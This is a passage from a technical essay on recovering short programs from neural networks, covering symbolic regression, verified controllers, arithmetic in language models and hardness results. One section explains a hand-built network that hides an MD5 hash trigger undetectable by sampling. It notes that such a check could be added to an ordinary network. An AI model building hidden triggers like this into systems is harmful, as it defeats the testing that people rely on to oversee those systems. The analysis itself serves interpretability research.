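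The choice of fallback affects these averages. If the search had returned "leave the string unchanged" whenever it ran out of time, it would have solved no more tasks, but its average on the random strings would have risen from 70% to about 88%, assuming the unsolved tasks have the usual share of unchanged strings.

Many components of neural networks are inactive on most inputs or do the same thing almost every time. For example, many attention heads mostly attend to the first token. A fidelity score for such a component is informative only next to the score of the best constant or do-nothing program. It also helps to score the recovered program separately on the inputs where that default is wrong. Mu and Andreas scored formulas for neurons by intersection over union (IoU) because many neurons are inactive on most inputs.

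### Reporting an inconclusive search

In Du's study, the search solved 32 of the 120 harder tasks within one second and 95 within ten. The 25 tasks on which it ran out of time also had solutions, because Du had built each of them from a solution with two rules. Taking a failure after one second as evidence that no program exists would therefore have been wrong for 88 tasks.

A search that finds no exact program can still narrow down the length of the shortest one. Du tried every single-rule program on 1,008 older tasks, which came from hidden programs with two to five rules. One rule was enough for 23 tasks. Another 226 had no single-rule solution but came from two-rule programs, so their shortest solutions have exactly two rules. For the remaining 759, the shortest solution has at least two rules and at most as many as the hidden program.

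If a search tries every program up to some length and finds no exact match, the shortest exact program must be longer than that. An upper limit on its length is harder to get, because a neural network doesn't come with a reference program that would set one. On a finite domain, a lookup table sets an upper limit, but it is usually too large to be useful.

When their method fails on a transformer that doesn't generalise, Huang and colleagues attribute the failure to the network. But they acknowledge that the method can miss a short program that exists, so a single failure is weak evidence about the network.

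### Programs as backup controllers

An approximate program can be useful if the network still runs most of the time and the program takes over only in an emergency. *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Magill and colleagues, 2019) presents such a backup for networks that control physical systems.

Their main example is a network that keeps a pendulum balanced upright. The state $s$ consists of the pendulum's angle $\eta$ and its angular velocity $\omega$. The pendulum starts within 20 degrees of upright and must stay within 90. Zhu and colleagues searched for a program of the form $\theta_1\eta+\theta_2\omega$ whose actions were close to the network's in simulations, with a large penalty for unsafe states. The result was

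$$a = -12.05\,\eta - 5.87\,\omega$$

where $a$ is the control action. If the pendulum leans right and is still moving right, the program pushes it strongly to the left.

To prove the program safe, a solver looks for a function $E$ with these properties:

- $E(s) > 0$ for every unsafe state.
- $E(s) \le 0$ for every starting state.
- $E(s') \le E(s)$ whenever the program's action leads from $s$ to $s'$.

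Under the program's control, $E$ starts at zero or below and never rises, so the pendulum can't reach an unsafe state. If the proof fails, the method uses the counterexample to look for another program.

The proof doesn't apply to the network, which may act differently from the program. So when the network runs, a monitor calculates the next state that the network's proposed action would produce. If $E$ is at or below zero in that state, the network's action goes ahead. Otherwise the program chooses the action, which keeps $E$ at or below zero. Zhu and colleagues report that this protection typically reduces performance by a few percent across their experiments. In the pendulum simulations, the program never had to intervene.

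Fidelity matters much less in this arrangement. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which a simple linear controller could make a robot stand up but not walk efficiently. Such a program would be a poor replacement for a network that makes the robot walk well, but it may be enough to keep the robot from falling.

The guarantee depends on the equations of motion, which Zhu and colleagues simplified with polynomial approximations, and on someone being able to define the unsafe states. Defining them is easy for a pendulum but much harder for a language model. The proof also covers only part of the allowed region, so the monitor may sometimes override a harmless action.

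### Exact programs or partial answers

The best argument for returning only exact programs is that other people can build on them. If twenty programs each match their component on every input it can receive, they can replace all twenty components without accumulating error. A proof about an exact program also holds for the network on the same domain. A program with 99% fidelity offers neither advantage, and the remaining 1% may contain the only inputs on which the component does anything interesting.

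A rule of returning only exact programs also needs a limit on length, because a lookup table is exact too. With both requirements, the rule would so far return almost nothing for language models. It would reject the formulas for Qwen's MLP layers and most of the programs for attention heads, even though some of them predict a good part of what their targets do.

Tan and colleagues defend partial answers by comparing them to physics. Newton's second law is useful even though its simple form leaves out air resistance and relativity, and adding those terms would make it harder to read for little gain in accuracy. The comparison is fair, but physicists can rely on the simple law because they know when the missing terms matter. A partial program should likewise come with a description of where it fails.

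Hayes and colleagues' method already collects some of this information, because it revises each program using the sentences on which that program scores worst. Publishing those sentences with the final programs would show readers where each description fails.

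## Which networks contain a short program

When a search ends without a match, either it missed a short program or the network doesn't contain one. Most functions have no short program. A lookup table for a function that turns ten bits into one takes 1,024 bits. There are $2^{1024}$ such functions but fewer than $2^{1000}$ programs shorter than 1,000 bits, so fewer than one function in 16 million has a program more than 24 bits shorter than its table.

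Networks can learn functions of this kind. In 2017 Zhang and colleagues gave the pictures in CIFAR-10 random labels, and a standard image network still learned nearly all of them. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures in ten classes, so for almost every random labelling, a program that reproduces the labels has to contain about

$$50{,}000 \times \log_2 10 \approx 166{,}000 \text{ bits}$$

No search could find a readable program for that network. But the same architecture generalised well when trained on the real labels, so the architecture alone doesn't determine whether a short program exists.

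### Generalisation as a sign of a program

A network that has only memorised its training data should fail on new inputs, so success on them suggests that it has learned something more compact than a lookup table. A more precise version of this idea is the RASP length-generalisation conjecture, under which a transformer trained on short inputs should also succeed on longer ones if the task has a short RASP program that works at every length.

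The conjecture is about tasks, so a transformer could generalise without running the short program. Huang and colleagues tested whether transformers that generalise do run such programs by trying to decompile them. They succeeded with 17 of the 22 transformers that generalised and none of the six that didn't. They also proved that a restricted form of their language, which rounds intermediate values and ignores positions, defines the same functions as C-RASP, which theorists use to predict which tasks transformers will generalise on. Some of the programs found in networks therefore belong to the class that the theory describes.

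Zach Furman's January 2026 essay *Deep learning as program synthesis* extends the idea to neural networks in general. Furman uses "program synthesis" to mean training itself, not a search through a grammar after training. He hypothesizes that training works because it finds simple programs, built from reusable parts, that explain the data.

One of Furman's main examples is a small transformer that learned addition modulo 113 from about 30% of the possible pairs. It first memorised those pairs and did no better than chance on the rest. After much longer training, its accuracy on the other pairs jumped to nearly 100%, around when a trigonometric structure appeared in its weights. Van Rossem and Saxe observed a similar change more directly when the lookup table they extracted from a parity network shrank to a small state machine.

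Furman acknowledges that such clean cases are rare but argues that the tools may be at fault. Someone who studied a games console one transistor at a time would probably not discover the program it runs. The argument is a fair warning against reading too much into a failed search, but it also makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because supporters can blame every failure on the tools. "Simple" here means simpler than memorising, so a network could consist entirely of reusable parts and still need a program of a million lines.

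### Planetary orbits

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer that learns to predict accurately also learns a physical law. They simulated ten million solar systems under Newton's law of gravitation and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict where each planet would be next. On new solar systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

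A network that predicts positions doesn't output forces, so they trained it further to predict the strength of the force between a planet and its sun. They then ran PySR on the predicted forces for five random samples of solar systems, with the two masses $m_1$ and $m_2$ and the distance $r$ as inputs. The correct law is $F \propto m_1m_2/r^2$. PySR returned these formulas, each up to a constant factor:

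| Sample | Formula for the force |
|---|---|
| 1 | $\left(\sin\left(\frac{1}{\sin(r-0.24)}\right)+1.45\right)\cdot\frac{1}{1/r+m_2}$ |
| 2 | $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ |
| 3 | $\cos(\sin(0.48/m_1))$ |
| 4 | $\sin(r+8569.2+1/m_1)$ |
| 5 | $\cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$ |

For comparison, they trained a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities. PySR recovered Newton's law from its predictions on every sample.

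The formulas support a weaker conclusion than that of Vafa and colleagues, who conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. A single network made all the predictions, and the samples were random. Three of the formulas don't contain the distance at all, and their values vary by less than a factor of two. When no short formula fits, PySR still returns one, and the formula it returns can easily change from one sample to the next. The experiment is good evidence that the network didn't compute Newton's law after the extra training, but not that it switched between five other laws. It also doesn't show how the original network predicted the orbits.

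That network may have contained a different short program. Kepler described orbits as ellipses before Newton, and someone who has seen enough of a planet's orbit can fit an ellipse to it and predict the rest of the path without knowing about forces. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found signs that transformers can do this.

Liu and colleagues first identified a flaw in the set-up used by Vafa and colleagues, which divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own random initial vector. Even after training, the best linear readout of these vectors explained only 86% of the variation in the true coordinates, so the network had to calculate distances from a poor representation of position. Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on plain numerical coordinates with some noise added, using simpler data with one planet and a fixed sun. They then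 varied how many past positions the network could see.

If a network sees only the last two positions, the natural way to predict the next one is

$$r_{i+1} \approx 2r_i - r_{i-1} + a(r_i)\,\Delta t^2$$

where $r_i$ is now the planet's position at step $i$, $a$ is the acceleration due to gravity and $\Delta t$ is the time between steps. The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, so the network has to work out the acceleration. With 100 positions, it can fit an ellipse instead. Liu and colleagues tested how well a linear readout of the networks' activations could recover each kind of quantity:

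| Quantity | Variation explained, 2 positions | Variation explained, 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Gravitational force | about 99.9% | about 90% |
| Shape and orientation of the ellipse | about 90% | about 99.8% |

The networks that were given more positions also predicted orbits more accurately. A search for a force law in one of them would probably fail, even if "fit an ellipse and continue along it" were a good description of its computation. But a linear readout shows only that a quantity is present, not that the network uses it, and Liu and colleagues didn't extract any formulas. They note that this kind of test requires researchers to know what to look for, and suggest symbolic regression as a way to avoid that requirement.

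### Arithmetic in language models

Addition has a short program that children learn at school, so it is a good test of whether language models learn short programs when they exist. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) divides earlier research into studies that find algorithms and studies that find heuristics.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, make the best-known case for heuristics. They studied how four language models answer prompts such as "226 − 68 =". In Llama-3-8B, their main example, every number up to 1,000 is a single token, so the model has to produce the whole answer in one step.

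Replacing units' activations with those from other prompts and measuring how the answer changed showed which units matter. About 200 units in each of 16 MLP layers were enough to compute most answers correctly. Many of these units respond to a simple pattern. One is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of answers in that range. Others respond to patterns such as an even first number. Each unit contributes a little to these scores, and the correct answer usually gets the highest total.

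For each of the four operations, Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the 3,200 most important units to patterns of this kind. Disabling all the units for one pattern lowered accuracy on prompts that fit that pattern by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. They call the whole mechanism a "bag of heuristics". It is far shorter than a table of the 501,501 possible additions with results up to 1,000, but much longer than the school method.

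A short program can describe such a collection if the rules follow a common formula. Suppose one rule favours answers that end in 8 and another favours answers from 155 to 164. Together they single out 158. If the network had one rule for every final digit and one for every block of ten, a two-line program could describe them all. McCracken and colleagues describe modular addition in this way, with each circle narrowing down the answer. But if every rule has its own arbitrary range, a program has to list the rules one by one. Nikankin and colleagues also found that some units fail to respond to prompts that fit their pattern, and a faithful program would have to include those gaps. They acknowledge that their list of patterns came from human inspection, so they may have missed a common formula.

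Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, argue that there is such a formula. They found that language models represent a number as a point on a helix, which combines the number's size with its position on several circles. One circle, for instance, repeats every ten numbers and so tracks the final digit. At some layers, a nine-parameter helix for the answer described the model's activations better than a general-purpose compression to 27 dimensions. They conclude that the models use the Clock algorithm, which adds angles. The evidence for the helix is strong, but the evidence for the Clock algorithm is weaker, because a different method could also produce an answer on a helix.

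Other work finds structure that resembles column addition. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) identifies separate groups of MLP units for the different digit positions, across a range of models and ways of splitting numbers into tokens. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) finds that when a model adds several numbers, its internal vectors cluster by output digit and, within each cluster, by the carry from the previous column. Errors are common when a vector falls between clusters.

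In the school method, a carry must also have the right effect. Dalton (2026) tested this on Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, an open language model, in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*. Dalton could read the carries from the model's activations with simple classifiers. Dalton then swapped activations between pairs of problems with opposite carries into one column, chosen so that the swap should change just one digit of the answer.

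Swapping activations with a learned method produced exactly the predicted answer in 8 of 64 cases for the finished model and 1 of 64 for an earlier version. Copying the activations directly never worked. The interventions may have targeted the wrong place, as Dalton notes, or the model may spread the carry over many components. Nobody has yet shown that these models have a carry variable that could appear in a recovered program. Dalton expects that the models use a mixture of abstract reasoning and heuristics.

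Part of the program may also be in the text a model writes. The finished model was 6.2 percentage points more accurate when it wrote out its working than when it gave only the answer. Blocking its attention to statements about carries changed its later predictions more than blocking its attention to random statements did. A search limited to the model's weights and a single output step could miss a procedure that runs over many written steps.

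### Handwritten digits

There may be no short program for recognising handwritten digits. Goworek and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra, which had turned a few rules for Breakout into a successful network, to write the weights of a network for this task. Astra again had to answer in a single reply without tools, and it could not see any of the images.

| Classifier | Accuracy on 10,000 test images |
|---|---|
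| Network written by Astra, mean of three | 49.6% |
| Comparison with the average image of each digit | 82.0% |
| Trained network with the same architecture | 96.7% |

Astra designed units that detect strokes, loops and other features, then matched them against several versions of each digit. The networks recognised 74 to 86% of zeros and ones but only 17 to 23% of nines, so explicit rules about digit shapes are evidently not enough to recognise every digit reliably.

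This only suggests that no short program exists, because Astra also lacked the data. The classifier with 82% accuracy takes a line or two of code plus ten average images, which contain 7,840 numbers that Astra had no way to know. The trained network has 26,506 weights, and it is unclear how far anyone could compress them without losing accuracy. A good program for this task might have a short procedure and a very long list of constants, in which case reading it would explain little about how to tell a 4 from a 9.

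### A network that almost always outputs 0

A network can also contain a short program that is very hard to find. The trading firm Jane Street published a complete network, including its weights, as a puzzle. The network takes text as input and outputs 0 for nearly every input anyone might try. Jane Street designed it by hand, using only whole numbers as weights.

The network calculates the MD5 hash of the text and outputs 1 only if it matches a hash stored in the weights. MD5 is a standard function that turns any text into 16 bytes with no visible relation to the text. In code, the whole network is roughly `md5(text) == stored_hash`.

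The last two layers make the comparison. For each byte of the hash, with value $v$, and the corresponding stored byte $x$, they compute

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(v-x-1) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(v-x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(v-x+1)$$

This equals 1 if $v = x$ and 0 for any other whole number. The final unit adds the 16 results and subtracts 15, so it outputs 1 only if all the bytes match.

A search that uses only inputs and outputs would almost certainly fail. There are $2^{128}$ possible hashes, about $3.4\times10^{38}$, so any sample of texts would almost certainly produce only zeros. The shortest program that matches such a sample is "return 0". It would pass every sampling test but miss the network's only interesting behaviour. Adjusting the input step by step to raise the output wouldn't work either, because the output stays at 0 and so doesn't show which changes help.

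A student named Alex solved the puzzle by studying the weights. Alex found the comparison and the stored bytes in the last two layers, then tried to solve the rest automatically by turning the network into a system of constraints. Merging units that only pass a value along reduced about two million nodes to 75,000, but the solver still didn't finish. A second solver, for yes-or-no variables, cut 200,000 variables to 20,000 but didn't solve it either.

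A plot of the layers' widths showed the same pattern 32 times in a row, which led to the solution. Many hash functions repeat a calculation in this way, so Alex ran some texts through the network, compared the second-to-last layer with the output of several common hash functions, and found that MD5 matched. Very few texts are needed for this test, because a wrong hash function would agree on all 16 bytes only about once in $10^{38}$ tries. Recording an intermediate layer made the search easy, while it would have been impossible with only the final output.

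Alex still had to find a text with the stored hash, and knowing the function doesn't give a practical way to reverse it. But Jane Street had left hints that the answer was two lowercase English words, and trying pairs from a long enough word list eventually produced it.

The one-line program doesn't quite match the network. Alex discovered that the network calculates the wrong hash for texts longer than 32 characters, a bug Jane Street hadn't intended, so a faithful program has to include the bug. The puzzle shows that a powerful solver can fail on a network that has a short program. It isn't evidence of how often trained networks have one, because Jane Street started with the program and built the network to implement it.

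### What the hardness results say

Virgolin and Pissis proved in *Symbolic Regression is NP-hard* (2022) that no algorithm can solve every symbolic regression problem in polynomial time unless P = NP. A fast method that always found the best formula would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems, which researchers believe is impossible.

An example with a single data point shows where the difficulty comes from. Suppose three variables have the values 6, 10 and 15, and the only operator is +. The formula 6 + 10 + 15 gives the target 31, but no formula gives 29. Deciding whether a target is a sum of given numbers, with repeats allowed, is NP-hard in general. The problem is hard only when the numbers are very large, and it would be trivial if the formula could include a fitted constant.

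In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that a standard logic problem called 3-SAT needs exponential time. Many other hardness results had assumed this hypothesis, as Lance Fortnow explained in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. The theorem of Virgolin and Pissis doesn't depend on it, and whether P equals NP is still open. But NP-hardness is no longer a good reason to expect a problem to take exponential time.

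Kearns and Valiant (1994), in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, assumed that certain cryptographic problems, such as factoring large numbers, are hard. They proved that, under this assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn every small Boolean formula, finite state machine or shallow threshold circuit from random examples for every distribution of those examples. A threshold circuit is essentially a neural network whose units are either on or off. The result holds even if the learner only has to predict slightly better than guessing and can represent its predictions in any form.

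Angluin's $L^*$ learns finite state machines efficiently by choosing which input sequences to test, but choosing the inputs isn't enough to learn circuits in general. Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali showed in 1986 how to build small circuits, each containing a secret key, whose outputs look random to any efficient observer, even one who chooses the inputs. Combined with later work, their construction needs only one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

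These assumptions are less certain than they were. On 5 December 2026, the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* reported weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. It named no algorithms, so it isn't publicly known whether any problem that Kearns and Valiant relied on has become easier. The 1986 construction would still work as long as some one-way function exists.

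These are all worst-case results, so they show that some problems are hard, but not that the problems posed by trained networks are. The cryptographic results are especially weak evidence about trained networks, because a network that generalises well after ordinary training has already learned its function efficiently from examples. Finding the shortest program could still be hard, since training produces weights rather than a formula. The cryptographic results also assume that the learner sees only inputs and outputs, whereas someone with the weights of a secret-key circuit may be able to read the key.

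The worst case matters more when someone has set some of a network's weights by hand, because they aren't limited to functions that training can learn. They could add a check like Jane Street's to an otherwise ordinary network.
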